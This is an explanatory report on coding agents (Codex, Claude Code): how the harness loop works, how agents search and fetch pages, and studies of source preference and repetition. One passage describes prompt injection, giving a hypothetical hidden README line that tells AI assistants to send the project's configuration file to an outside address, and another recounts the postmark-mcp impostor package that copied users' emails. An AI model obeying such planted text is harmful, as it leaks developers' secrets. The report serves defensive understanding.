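# How coding agents depend on the quality of the sources they read

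## What coding agents read and how text becomes action

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading files, searching the web, editing code and running commands. A developer gives it a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and the agent works through it in many small steps, often with nobody watching each one. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two well-known examples.

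Some of what an agent needs is trained-in knowledge, which the model can use without looking anything up. That knowledge stops at a cutoff date. Anthropic lists June 2026 for its current models, so by December 2026 they lack half a year of new releases, renamed functions and security fixes. For the rest, the agent reads sources, meaning any text from outside the model, from official documentation to a package's one-line description in a public listing. Often nobody has checked that text. A mistake in it can become a bug or a command that runs on the developer's machine.

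### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies its tools, loads files for it to read and carries out its commands. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, definitions of the available tools and the developer's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and what to do with it. The harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model returns a final answer.

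Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows a small job through the cycle. A developer asks for a fix to the failing tests in a login module. The model requests a test run, which shows three failures. It reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, runs the tests again and, once they pass, reports that it has finished. By the time it makes the edit, all the information it has about this bug is text that the harness has pasted into its context.

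A model's context is all the text it can read when it decides its next step. Much of that text is loaded before the developer types anything. According to Anthropic's account of a typical session, Claude Code starts by loading the project's instruction file, notes from earlier sessions, and the names or short descriptions of extra tools and skills. The context then grows with each file the agent reads and the output of each command it runs. When the context nears the model's limit, the harness replaces older parts with a summary, which can lose instructions from early in the conversation.

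The harness labels the text it gives the model. In Codex, each item in the initial prompt carries a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it. But the label doesn't guarantee that the model will treat the text accordingly. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why by comparing language models with databases. A database engine processes a query and the data in it differently, so a programmer can guarantee that a customer's name never runs as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far. Training it to favour labelled instructions makes it less likely to mistake data for instructions, but it can still do so.

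The labels are also coarse. According to Anthropic's glossary, the contents of CLAUDE.md, an instruction file that may be in a shared repository, reach the model inside a user message or, with some models, under the system role. A line a colleague added last year can therefore have the same authority as the request the developer just typed, or higher authority.

### Kinds of source and who controls them

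Early harnesses selected what the model read. According to Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026), the first internal version of Claude Code searched an index of the project and gave the model relevant snippets before each response. The company later gave the model a search tool and let it find its own material. The model now largely chooses what the agent reads, from text that many different people control. The table includes trained-in knowledge, though it is not strictly a source, because at every step the model can rely on it instead of reading a source.

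| Kind of text | What the agent gets from it | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained-in knowledge | General skill, and a memory of libraries as they stood before the cutoff | The company that trained the model |
| Repository files | Existing code, comments, configuration, README | The project's maintainers and anyone whose changes they accept |
| Instruction files | Commands and conventions for this project | The same people, sometimes with an agent as first drafter |
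| Official documentation | How a library or service should behave | Its maintainers or vendor |
| llms.txt | A summary of a website with links to pages that suit agents | Anyone who can publish at that web address |
| Forums and tutorials | Worked solutions and workarounds | Any author, subject to whatever moderation the site has |
| Package registries | Names, versions, descriptions and the code itself | Each package's publisher, under the registry's rules |
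| Tool descriptions | What a tool does and when to use it | Whoever runs the server that offers the tool |

Instruction files come closest to direct orders. More than 60,000 open-source projects use the AGENTS.md format, according to its website, and the sample files there are mostly commands to install dependencies and run tests. According to the site's FAQ, an agent will try to run the checks that such a file lists. Large projects can have many of these files, and the one nearest to the edited code takes precedence. OpenAI's main repository had 88 of them when the page was written.

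An llms.txt file directs agents to a project's documentation. It contains the project's name, a short summary and a list of links, preferably to plain-text versions of the pages. Howard (2024) proposed it in *The /llms.txt file, v2* because web pages surround their content with menus and scripts that waste an agent's limited context. In the August 2026 revision, Howard reports that thousands of sites publish an llms.txt file and that coding agents use these files to find API references and tutorials.

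The model chooses tools by reading their descriptions. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside services, each server sends a list of its tools with a name and usually a description for each, and the list may change. The specification requires client software to distrust a tool's annotations (notes on how the tool behaves) unless they come from a trusted server.

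Researchers can see only part of what coding agents read. In *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, Gao and Chen (2026) could trace which repository documents agents opened in 557 real sessions, but not the websites the agents read in a browser or what the model had learned in training.

### Source quality

A source can fail its reader in five different ways, and doing well on four of them does not make up for the fifth. A good source is:

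- Accurate: it matches how the software behaves. A reference page fails here if it gives a timeout in seconds and the function expects milliseconds.
- Current: it matches the version in use. A tutorial fails if it calls a method that the library dropped two major versions ago.
- Complete: it contains what the task requires. A quickstart fails if it shows how to send one request and leaves out the limit of ten per second.
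- Clear: it allows one reading. A configuration guide fails if it lists both `secure` and `useTLS` and never explains which setting wins.
- Authentic: it comes from whoever it appears to come from. A package listing fails if it carries a vendor's name and a stranger uploaded it.

An agent can sometimes find the first two kinds of failure by running the code, since a call to a missing method produces an error. But a missing rate limit may go unnoticed until the app has real traffic. Failures of authenticity are the hardest to notice this way, because a good forgery runs as expected.

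### An example: adding email to an app

In the following invented session, a developer opens the code for a small online shop written in JavaScript and asks a coding agent to "add email sending to this app".

The project's AGENTS.md is already in the agent's context. The agent lists the files, reads the one that records the project's dependencies and finds no email library. It then has to decide whether to search. The model remembers several email libraries well enough to start writing code immediately, but if one of them changed after the training cutoff, the context contains no sign of the change. A line in AGENTS.md such as "check the current documentation before adding a dependency" could lead the agent to search. A later error message could too, but by then the agent will have built on the old version.

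When the agent searches, the results might include a vendor's documentation, a tutorial from 2022, a forum thread and an article that compares ten email services. The agent chooses which page to open based on the titles and a few lines of each. Whatever it opens is added to its context and stays there while it writes the code.

Two of the pages give conflicting advice on where to put the secret API key. The tutorial puts it in the source code, while the documentation keeps it in an environment variable so that it will not leak when someone publishes the repository. A forum user also reports that the official example crashes and offers a workaround. The agent must decide which source to trust, and always siding with the vendor gives the wrong answer if the forum user has found a real bug.

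The developer never named a provider, so the agent also chooses the service. This is a business decision as much as a technical one, because the developer will pay the bills and may not notice that anyone made a choice. The agent could base its choice on the comparison article, even if one of the ten vendors wrote it. Vendors already address agents that are choosing a service. Postmark, an email service, has a banner on its website offering to teach "your AI coding agent how to send email" with its product.

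The next step is *what to install*, where the agent copies a package name from some text into a command. One failure of authenticity at this step involved Postmark's name. Someone published a package called `postmark-mcp` on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript, where Postmark had never published a server of its own. According to SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails*, the impostor copied the genuine project's code from GitHub and added one line that sent the publisher a blind copy of every email. Postmark said in its notice that the publisher built trust over 15 versions before adding the line in version 1.0.16. The package had about 1,500 downloads a week. Even a careful reader of the listing would have seen little sign that anything was wrong, because the tool did what its description promised. The incident does not measure how agents choose packages,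 since people could install this one too.

Installing a package used to be enough to run a stranger's code, because npm automatically ran any setup scripts in the package. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced that npm 12, released in July 2026, blocks those scripts unless the developer allows them. But the package's ordinary code still runs as soon as the app loads it, which in this session happens a few steps later.

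Last, the agent decides *whether and how to test*. AGENTS.md lists `npm test`, so the agent runs it. The project's tests replace outside services with stand-ins, so they pass even though no email leaves the machine. If the agent had read the provider's page on test accounts, it could have sent a real email to a dummy address. That test would also pass with the impostor package, because the email would still arrive.

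### How sources mislead

Some of the problems in this session come from honest mistakes. The 2022 tutorial was meant to help and was correct at the time. Fixing the page, or checking it against the installed version, solves the problem.

Text written to persuade is harder to correct because it may contain no false statements. A sponsored comparison article can list every price correctly and still steer the choice by using criteria that favor its sponsor. Even a one-sentence tool description can be slanted this way, and its author has a reason to slant it, because the model chooses tools by reading their descriptions. Checking facts doesn't help much when the facts were selected to persuade, so the agent would have to consider who wrote the text and what they left out.

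Planted instructions can misdirect an agent even if it believes nothing false. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for placing text in a source so that a model treats it as an instruction. The README of an email package might contain a line, invisible on the rendered page, that tells AI assistants to send the project's configuration file to some address "for diagnostics". A human reader would find that odd, but the model receives the line as part of the same stream of text as the developer's request.

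Following instructions in sources is a large part of a coding agent's job, so telling agents to ignore all such instructions would not work. An installation guide, for example, is a list of commands. The text version of Anthropic's page on the agent loop begins, above the title, with an instruction to fetch the site's llms.txt before exploring further, and an agent that follows it will probably do better work. A single sentence can also be both technical advice and advertising, such as "Always use our SDK to send email" on a vendor's documentation page, and an agent may take it as an order.

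### From a reading error to a command

A person who reads a bad tutorial still has to type the command, and may have second thoughts while typing. In an agent, the step from reading to acting is much shorter because the model's output is the command. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, that output can be "any command you could run". On a typical machine, such commands can access the developer's files, saved passwords and access keys, and can publish code under the developer's name.

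David C describes this arrangement using a term from computer security, the "confused deputy", which is a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Ordinary software with this flaw can be repaired, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable", so the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. The agent's access also determines how much damage it can do when there is no attacker. For example, a setup guide may begin with a command that wipes and rebuilds the database. That is correct on a new installation, but an agent that runs it on a live shop's database deletes the orders.

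The harness sits between the model's text and the action, and it can refuse to run a call. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the developer before every file edit and shell command. Recent versions start in auto mode, where a separate model reviews most actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. The agent receives a refusal as more text and typically tries another way. Safeguards also may not cover every tool. Codex's sandbox covers its own shell tool but not tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits. Claude Code can restore files it has edited, but it cannot recall an email or undo a change to a remote database.

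An agent's command to install a package looks the same whether the agent found the package's name in the vendor's documentation or in a forum post by the person who uploaded a forged package. The reviewer, whether a person or a classifier, has to know which text the name came from to tell the two cases apart.

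## When agents look things up and what they open

The agent in the email example had to decide whether to search the web or write code from memory. With OpenAI's search tool, the model decides based on the prompt, and Claude Code also leaves the decision largely to the model.

If the model does search, text from the web goes through several steps before it reaches the model's context. The model writes a query, receives a list of results and picks a page. The harness or a remote service then fetches the page or finds a stored copy, converts it to plain text and often passes it to another model to summarize. Information can be lost at each step, and the main model often has no sign that anything is missing.

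### The query and the result list

Because the model writes the query, its trained-in knowledge also shapes what it finds. If it searches for a function that the library has since removed, it will tend to find old pages. According to Anthropic, one search call in Claude Code can run up to eight searches, and the model can limit them to certain websites or exclude some. Developers who build on OpenAI's tool can set similar filters, with up to 100 allowed or blocked domains. Allowing only official documentation excludes the 2022 tutorial in the example, but also the forum thread that reports a bug in the official code.

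Claude Code's search tool returns only titles and web addresses, so the model has to choose a page without seeing any of its text. An outdated page with a good title looks as promising as any other. Other products also return snippets. A company can connect its own search service to Anthropic's desktop app, which then uses at most ten results and cuts each snippet to 600 characters.

Agents also have limits on how much they can search in total. An interactive Claude Code session allows 200 search calls, and this allowance refills over time. At the limit, the harness returns a notice with instructions for the model to continue with what it has and mention the limit in its answer. OpenAI's tool caps how much text from search results it returns in one run, though developers can lift that cap for long research tasks.

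### Live pages and cached copies

An agent can search the live web or a stored copy. By default, Codex searches a stored copy, an index of web results that OpenAI maintains. According to OpenAI's *Config basics*, this reduces the agent's exposure to prompt injection from live pages, but developers should still treat the results as untrusted. Codex switches to live results if the developer starts it with the `--search` option or gives it full access to the machine.

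A stored copy can be out of date. If a library published a security fix yesterday, the index may not have it. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a ChatGPT feature that, like Codex's search, relies on the company's indexed and cached pages. The feature's coverage and freshness vary by site, page and language, and it cannot retrieve a page that the index lacks. By default, Codex can't use its shell to fetch the live page instead, because OpenAI turns off network access for the commands that the agent runs and controls web search separately.

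OpenAI's search tool for outside developers defaults to live access instead, so two agents that run on the same model can read different versions of the same page.

In June 2026, Codex gained a middle option, called "indexed" mode. According to *Indexed Web Search* (2026), a third-party blog post, this mode runs queries live but lets the agent open only addresses that OpenAI's servers approve. Developers cannot add addresses to the approved list, so an agent could find a small new library's documentation in the results but be unable to open it. The post also warns that snippets in live results can expose the agent to planted instructions even if it never opens a page.

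Claude Code fetches pages live and keeps each response for 15 minutes, according to the September 2026 version of Anthropic's *Tools reference*. If an address redirects to another website, as often happens when a project moves its documentation, the tool returns the new address and the model has to make another call. In manual mode, the harness needs the developer's approval before it fetches a page, except from a built-in set of documentation sites, so established documentation is a little easier to open than a page on an unfamiliar site.

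### How a page becomes an answer

In Claude Code, most of the loss of page content happens after the fetch. The tool converts the page to Markdown, a simple text format, and cuts very long pages at a fixed length. For most pages, the main model writes a question about the page, a separate model call reads the converted text to answer it, and only the answer goes into the main model's context.

The September version of Anthropic's reference called this "lossy by design". An answer may say that a page doesn't mention something only because the question didn't ask about it. Suppose the agent in the email example asks how to send a message with a certain library. The answer gives the right function call, but it may leave out the page's limit of ten messages per second and its notice that this version will stop working in March, because the agent didn't ask about either. The agent would then write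 its code without knowing about them.

The agent can also lose a page's exact wording. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025) examined the tool in October 2025 and found a prompt that asked the page-reading model for a concise response and limited quotations to 125 characters. That is about two lines of code, so the model would have had to shorten or describe any longer example. The inspection is more than a year old, and Anthropic has changed the tool since.

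In recent versions, when a user signs in with a claude.ai account, a subagent (a helper agent with its own context) fetches and reads the page. By default it runs on Haiku, Anthropic's line of small models. The main agent sends it an address and a question and receives only its final reply. A developer can press Ctrl+O in the terminal to see the question and the answer.

This design exists because the context is limited in size. When Anthropic gave Claude Code a link to the Claude Code documentation, the model loaded large parts of it to find answers that fit in one sentence. Anthropic then built a subagent that searches the documentation separately and returns the answer. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, also has a separate agent read web pages by default, so the full text never enters the main agent's context.

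Other designs let the model itself select the text. With Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, which developers use in their own applications, recent Claude models can write code that filters a page before it enters the context. OpenAI's tool has separate actions for opening a page and for finding text within it. These methods can preserve the original wording, but they depend on the model selecting the right text.

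Conversion can also fail. *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted* describes a case in which a page's styling code used up Claude Code's entire content allowance, leaving no room for the documentation. The evidence is thin, because it comes from one person's small set of tests, and the tests of the developer tool relied on Claude's own description of what it had received.

Files in the repository reach the model more directly than web pages do. Claude Code returns their actual text, up to 25,000 tokens (word fragments) per call by default. If the agent tries to read a longer file whole, it usually gets the first part, with a notice of how much it received and how to read more. This notice lets the model detect that text is missing, which it often can't do from a short answer about a web page.

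### What agents open in a repository

Gao and Chen analysed 557 real coding-agent sessions that developers had shared, 380 of them from Claude Code. They divided the sessions into 94,813 events, such as reading a file, running a test or reasoning about the next step. Of these events, 3,033 (3.2%) involved documents, and 57% of the sessions had at least one such event.

| Document type | Share of all 3,033 document events | Share of the 1,615 lookups |
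|---|---|---|
| Instruction files | 35.4% | 33.7% |
| Agents' working notes | 25.1% | 23.7% |
| Tasks and requirements | 9.9% | 8.0% |
| Configuration documents | 6.8% | 12.1% |
| README files | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Architecture documents | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| API references | 1.3% | 2.3% |

Working notes are plans, review logs and similar files that agents write for their own use. Together with instruction files, they make up 60.5% of all document events, including writing and editing, while API references make up 1.3%. For lookups alone (reading, searching and finding documents), the shares are 57.4% and 2.3%. Gao and Chen's sample included extra sessions from less common agents. When they reweighted it to match the mix of agents in the full collection, working notes and instruction files fell to about half of all lookups.

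The study counts only documents that are separate files in the repository, plus a few calls to documentation tools. Projects often publish API references on websites or write them as comments in source code, which the study doesn't cover, so its data don't show that agents ignore these references. The study also undercounts how often agents see instruction files, because the harness loads many of them when a session starts and the study counts them only if the agent later opens or edits them. An agent can therefore receive an outdated instruction in a session where the data show no lookup.

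The exact shares are also provisional because nobody checked the document classifier against human judgement. Rules based on file names and paths left 54% of the document events unsorted, and a language model labelled most of the files behind them. That step produced the working-notes category. Gao and Chen are more confident that such notes are common than that their share is exactly 25.1%.

Agents mostly opened or edited documents without an instruction to do so. Gao and Chen classified 70.2% of document events as self-initiated, 20.4% as responses to the user and 7.5% as responses to a failure. For lookups alone, the self-initiated share was 62.5% and the failure share 9.7%. They inferred each trigger from the four preceding events, so an event with an earlier cause was probably counted as self-initiated, and the self-initiated share may be too high.

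Documents also played a small part in recovering from errors. The sessions contained 2,034 failures, meaning failed tests, failed builds or tool errors. The agent first responded by reading code in 31.0% of them and by retrying the same action in 19.9%. It read a document first in only 5.4% (109 cases), a count that excludes web searches. The outcome is known for only 11 of those 109 cases, too few to tell whether reading documentation works better than the alternatives.

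If code based on the outdated tutorial in the email example fails, the agent will more likely inspect or rerun the code than return to a document, at least for files in the repository. It may work around the error without finding out that the tutorial was wrong.

### What agents do after reading

Gao and Chen also measured how often an action occurred in the three events after a lookup, and divided that rate by the rate after other events in the same sessions. They call this ratio the lift. A lift of 1 means the action was equally common in both cases, and a lift of 0.5 means it was half as common after a lookup.

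Lift can mislead if agents read documents mainly at certain stages of a task. An agent that has just started a job reads a lot and has nothing to test yet, so testing would be rare after a lookup even if reading had no effect. The researchers therefore also calculated an adjusted odds ratio. The odds of an action are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The adjusted ratio compares the odds after a lookup with the odds at other moments, using a statistical model to account for the stage of the task, the position in the session, the session's length and the type of agent. As with lift, 1 means no difference.

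| Action within three events | After a lookup | After other events | Lift | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a test | 0.5% | 2.2% | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Build the software | 0.4% | 2.5% | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Edit code | 23.2% | 22.1% | 1.05 | 1.33 |

Agents tested less often soon after reading. Both measures show this, and the 95% interval for the adjusted ratio (0.25 to 0.60) is well below 1. But the rates are low everywhere. A rate of 0.5% means a test followed only about eight of the 1,615 lookups.

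The result does not show that reading makes agents skip tests. Three events is a short window, and agents may spend much of it reading further. After opening a document, they opened another 27% of the time and turned to reasoning 24.5% of the time. An agent could read three files, write the code and then test it thoroughly, and the lookups would still count as untested. The study is also observational, so a factor left out of the model could explain the pattern. For instance, agents may consult documents more on tasks that have no tests to run.

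Gao and Chen also found no case in which an agent explicitly used a document to check its code. An agent could have compared the two in its reasoning, which the tool records don't show. But the data show no sign that agents routinely test what they have just read, and a false statement in a document may stay in an agent's plan for some time before anything contradicts it.

It is unclear whether agents edit more code after looking something up, because the two measures disagree. The lift of 1.05 (interval 0.86 to 1.27) is compatible with no difference, while the adjusted odds ratio of 1.33 (interval 1.09 to 1.62) points to more editing after a lookup. One plausible explanation is that lookups are concentrated at stages when agents edit less, which hides a real link in the simple comparison. But the adjustment depends on how well the researchers identified those stages, and they used a rough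 rule. For example, it labels everything after an error as debugging until a test or build passes.

A code edit was the next event after only 3 of 1,328 document reads. This doesn't show that the documents had little influence on the code, since an agent normally reasons before it edits, and a document can influence code that the agent writes much later.

Agents also write many of the documents they read. In the sessions, agents created or edited documents 1,401 times, compared with the 1,615 lookups. Gao and Chen examined 33,097 pull requests (proposed changes to a repository) that agents had opened on GitHub, and 41.5% of them changed documentation. When a pull request changed code and documentation in separate steps, the code came first 82.5% of the time. Agents changed AGENTS.md files in 692 pull requests and CLAUDE.md files in 362. Agents take instructions from these files, so they may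 follow a mistake that another agent wrote there.

The developers in the session data chose to share their work, and the pull requests come from public projects that adopted agents early. Ten projects account for 44.7% of the pull requests. Agents working on private company code may read and write differently.

### The websites that agents open

Neither Gao and Chen nor the makers' documentation for these web tools provides counts of the websites that coding agents open, but partial records exist. OpenAI's search tool can give developers the full list of addresses the model consulted, which is often longer than the list it cites. Claude Code identifies its page requests with a label that begins with "Claude-User", so the owner of a documentation site can count them in the server's logs. Those logs don't show agents that read a cached copy, as Codex does by default, because those agents never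 contact the site.

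## How agents weigh one source against another

When an agent sees only titles and addresses, it can use a source's name to estimate its quality, because a page on a library's official site is more likely to be accurate than one on an unknown blog. Source preference is a tendency to favour or avoid items because of where they come from when their content is the same.

The best experiments on source preference concern shopping, hotels, scholarly papers and general facts. Their bearing on coding agents is an inference.

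### When a name is a good guide

Human developers use the same shortcut. In interviews for *To Reuse or Not To Reuse?* (2021), every participant trusted official documentation and well-regarded sites such as Stack Overflow more readily than sources they hardly knew.

Language models can also judge a site's standing fairly well from its name. In *AuthorityBench*, Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) asked five open models to rank web domains by authority. They compared the rankings with PageRank, a score based on how many sites link to a domain and how important those sites are. Given only the names, the best model produced a ranking that had a correlation of about 0.75 with PageRank, where 1 is a perfect match. Adding text from the pages usually made the rankings worse. On 120 yes/no questions, filtering the retrieved documents by authority made the models' answers more accurate.

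But Yao and colleagues picked subjects such as medicine, where obscure sites often spread misinformation. In programming, a page that thousands of sites link to can describe an old version of the software, and the unknown forum user in the email example may have found a real bug. Names can also be forged, as with the package that used Postmark's name.

### Measuring preference in live searches

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 4,822 requests: 1,500 for products, 786 for accommodation and 2,536 for scholarly papers. Each model wrote its own query and received up to ten live web results, each with a title, snippet and address. It could not open the pages. It then selected as many results as it judged worth showing the user.

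An agent may select a site often because the site has better items or appears higher in the list. To rule out item quality, the researchers divided each request into requirements, such as a colour or a price limit, and had a separate model check each result against them without seeing the source. They compared only items from different sources that met exactly the same requirements. To rule out position, they reran each list in every rotation, so that each item appeared once in each position.

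In each comparison, the agent selects one item and not the other, or there is a tie because it selects both or neither. A simple average of these outcomes would depend on which rivals a source happened to face. Song and colleagues therefore fitted a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rate competitors from the results of their matches. It gives each source *s* a rating β, with the average source at 0. Another parameter, ν, controls how common ties are. The preference score τ is the predicted chance of winning against the average source minus the chance of losing:

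$$\tau_s = \frac{e^{\beta_s} - 1}{e^{\beta_s} + 1 + \nu e^{\beta_s/2}}$$

For a source with a rating of 0.5 and ν = 1, the score is (1.649 − 1) / (1.649 + 1 + 1.284) = 0.649 / 3.933, or about 0.165. The model predicts that the agent will select this source's items in 41.9% of comparisons with the average source and the average source's items in 25.4%, a difference of 16.5 percentage points. The remaining comparisons are ties. If ν were 3, ties would be more common and the same rating would give a score of about 0.10.

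All 12 models preferred some sources and avoided others in each of the three domains. Song and colleagues examined the four most frequent sources in each domain, which gave 144 combinations of model and source. The preference or avoidance was statistically clear in 110 of them, with a median score of +15 points for preferred sources and −18 for avoided ones. The direction was mostly consistent across models. All 12 preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, a similar store. Ten preferred Booking.com, and six avoided Expedia.

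The searches for scholarly papers also returned some sites that developers use:

| Site | Preference scores across the 12 models (points) |
|---|---|
| GitHub Pages | +8 to +17 |
| GitHub | −10 to +19 |
| Medium | −26 to −5 |
| Reddit | −38 to −21 |

These scores may not carry over to coding, because the agents were looking for papers. The requirements left out "is a paper" on the assumption that every result would be one, so a Reddit thread on the right topic could meet them all and an agent would still be right to skip it. Some of the measured preference may therefore be for a kind of page rather than for a source's name.

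### When the worse item wins

Song and colleagues also compared pairs in which one item met one more requirement than the other. They counted how often the agent selected the worse item and left out the better one.

| Source of the worse item | Source of the better item | How often the worse item won (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

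These rates cover only comparisons in which the agent selected exactly one of the two items, so they don't mean that 68% of searches go wrong. The preferred source also had the better item more often than the worse one. In GPT-5.4-nano's searches for papers, for example, it had the better item in 20,538 of these comparisons and the worse item in 6,489.

The sources that models preferred tended to be better. Among the 20 sources each model saw most often, those whose items met more requirements on average also had higher preference scores, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.78 depending on the domain. Choosing by source is a shortcut that often works, which may be why a model would learn it.

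Avoiding a source did more harm than preferring one. When shopping, GPT-5.6-Luna chose a worse item from a neutral source over a better item from an avoided source 78% of the time, but chose a worse item from a preferred source over a better one from a neutral source only 30% of the time. Most models showed the same pattern in every domain. If it holds for coding, the larger risk may be that an agent passes over a correct answer on a site it avoids.

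### Hiding and swapping names

The live searches can't separate the effect of a name from other differences between items, so Song and colleagues ran two further experiments to do that.

In one test, they showed 11 of the models the same lists again, first with the addresses removed and the source names masked in the text, then with the addresses restored, and finally with the names restored too. Between the first and last versions, the average score of preferred sources rose by 5.8 points and that of avoided sources fell by 5.9. For nine of the 11 models, restoring the addresses alone accounted for over 80% of the change. These shifts are smaller than the typical scores of the most common sources, so the items' text probably explains part of the original preference.

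In the other experiment, the researchers took pairs of items that met the same requirements, one from a preferred source and one from an avoided source. They masked the names in the text and showed the model each pair in both orders, with the real addresses and with the addresses swapped. The model had to choose exactly one item. This design cancels out any preference for an item's text or position.

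GPT-5.6-Luna chose the product with the preferred address 63.5% of the time and the other product 36.5% of the time, a difference of 27 points. The difference was positive for every model in every domain. It ranged from 19 to 65 points for products, 9 to 21 for papers, and 2.5 to 24 for hotels, where three of the 12 results were too uncertain to rule out zero.

This is the study's clearest evidence that a name alone changes choices. But a name can have the most effect when the choice is forced and the two items are equally good. A coding agent can open both pages and compare them, unless it stops after the first.

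### How the shortcut can arise

Song and colleagues also created a source preference where none had existed. They trained three small models to choose the better of two products using direct preference optimization, which shows a model a good and a bad answer and makes the good one more likely. Each product carried the name of an invented shop, such as Kelto or Varnis. The right answer was always the better product, but in 80% of the 5,000 training pairs that product came from the same shop.

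When products met the same requirements, the trained models chose the favoured shop 70% to 75% of the time, compared with about 50% before training. When the shop had the better product in only 20% of the training pairs, the models chose it less than 29% of the time. Training on balanced pairs also removed an existing preference for Amazon over three rivals, reducing its share of choices from 54%–63% to about 50%.

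The experiment shows one way that a preference can arise, but not how commercial models acquired theirs. If official documentation led to working code more often during a model's training, the model could learn to rely on official addresses in the same way. It might then rely on an official page even when it is out of date.

Agents also rely on source names when information is missing. When a request set a price limit and the snippets gave no price, some agents guessed the price from the shop's name. One chose a shirt from Walmart because it judged Walmart more likely to sell it for under $50. When Song and colleagues added the same acceptable price to both products, all five models they tested chose the preferred source less often, by 3 to 28 percentage points. The effect was smallest for Qwen3.5-27B, which still chose the preferred source about 94% of the time.

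Search results about code may not show which version a page covers. Claude Code's results don't include snippets, so its model has even less information than the shopping agents had.

### Identical content under different names

Live web search results differ in content as well as source, which makes the effect of the source hard to isolate. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models pairs of news stories, papers or products with the same meaning but different source names. The larger models had stronger preferences than the smaller ones, and models with strong preferences tended to rank the sources alike. This fits the broad agreement that Song and colleagues found among a newer set of models.

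The models' preferences also depended on the subject. They chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time on health topics, but only 19% of the time on computer vision. A coding agent that does the same might trust a database company's advice on its own database more than its advice on web design.

The form of a source's name also affected how often models chose it. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name and 53% of the time under its handle on X, @apfactcheck. Models generally treated different names for the same source alike if the names looked similar. Khan and colleagues warn that an impostor could exploit this by choosing a name that resembles a trusted one.

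Models do not reliably choose the sources they say they trust. In Khan and colleagues' tests, the match between stated and actual preferences varied widely by model and type of source. A developer who wants to know whether an agent favours certain documentation sites would have to observe which ones it chooses.

A preference for trusted names may not lead to more citations of famous sites. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, compared six AI search engines with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries, mostly about general topics such as entertainment and sports. The AI engines tended to cite less popular domains, and 37% of the domains in the study appeared only in their results. But the study is observational, and the citations depend on both which pages the engine retrieved and which ones the model chose.

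### Conflicting facts and repeated claims

Choosing between two sources that disagree is harder than choosing between two that offer equally good items. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 open models resolve such conflicts. They built 7,440 pairs of tables, and the two tables in each pair differed in one fact, such as a date of birth. The tables described invented people, buildings, products and other things, so the models could not rely on knowledge from training.

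The researchers measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to invented sources. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both agencies and newspapers above both individuals and social media accounts.

Repetition reversed this order. When the same table from one social media account appeared twice, against a single government table, all 13 models favoured the social media version, with an average shift of 30 points. Repeating the table had much more effect than attributing it to more accounts. The shift was 34 points when the two copies came from different accounts, but only 6 points when a single table listed both accounts as its sources.

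Programming tutorials often copy from one another. An agent that reads three copies of an outdated example and one correct official page could still follow the outdated example.

Schuster and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, which had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. A current coding agent can reason at length and check a claim by running code, so it may be less swayed by repetition. Reasoning alone may not be enough, though, since Song and colleagues' agents reasoned before each choice and still showed source preferences.

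### Whether instructions help

All three groups tried to change the models' behaviour with prompts. Their results depended heavily on the instruction.

| Study | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Do not favour any news source | Little change, and sometimes a stronger preference |
| Khan and colleagues | Put price first when choosing a seller | GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest offer 70% of the time, up from 48.4% |
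| Song and colleagues | The source's address has no relation to the price | Choice of the preferred source changed by −1.1 to +1.3 points |
| Song and colleagues | The avoided retailer is usually cheap | Choice of the preferred source fell by 7 to 23 points |
| Schuster and colleagues | Assess the sources' credibility and ignore repetition | Repetition had less effect but usually still distorted the original order |

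Telling a model to be neutral did little to reduce its preference between retailers. An instruction worked better when it gave the model something specific to use, such as price. Calling the avoided retailer cheap reduced the preference, but only by adding an opposite assumption that might be false. Writing that instruction also required knowing in advance which retailer the model avoided.

Further training worked better against repetition. Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, and combined this with a prompt about credibility. The combination reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% and kept at least 72.5% of the model's original preferences among sources.

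These results suggest that a coding agent would do better with an instruction such as "use the documentation for the version installed in this project" than with "judge all sources fairly", though none of the three studies tested such an instruction on code.

### The closest tests with developer sources

No published experiment appears to have tested whether agents follow official documentation or a forum post when the two disagree. The closest tests use material from inside a repository.

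In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four coding agents add a feature to a small web application for managing tasks and projects. The code could follow either of two styles, and both passed the tests. The researchers varied which style each existing file used and told the agents to follow the existing conventions. When the three task files used one style and the three project files used the other, the agents followed the task files 96% of the time, because the new feature also concerned tasks.

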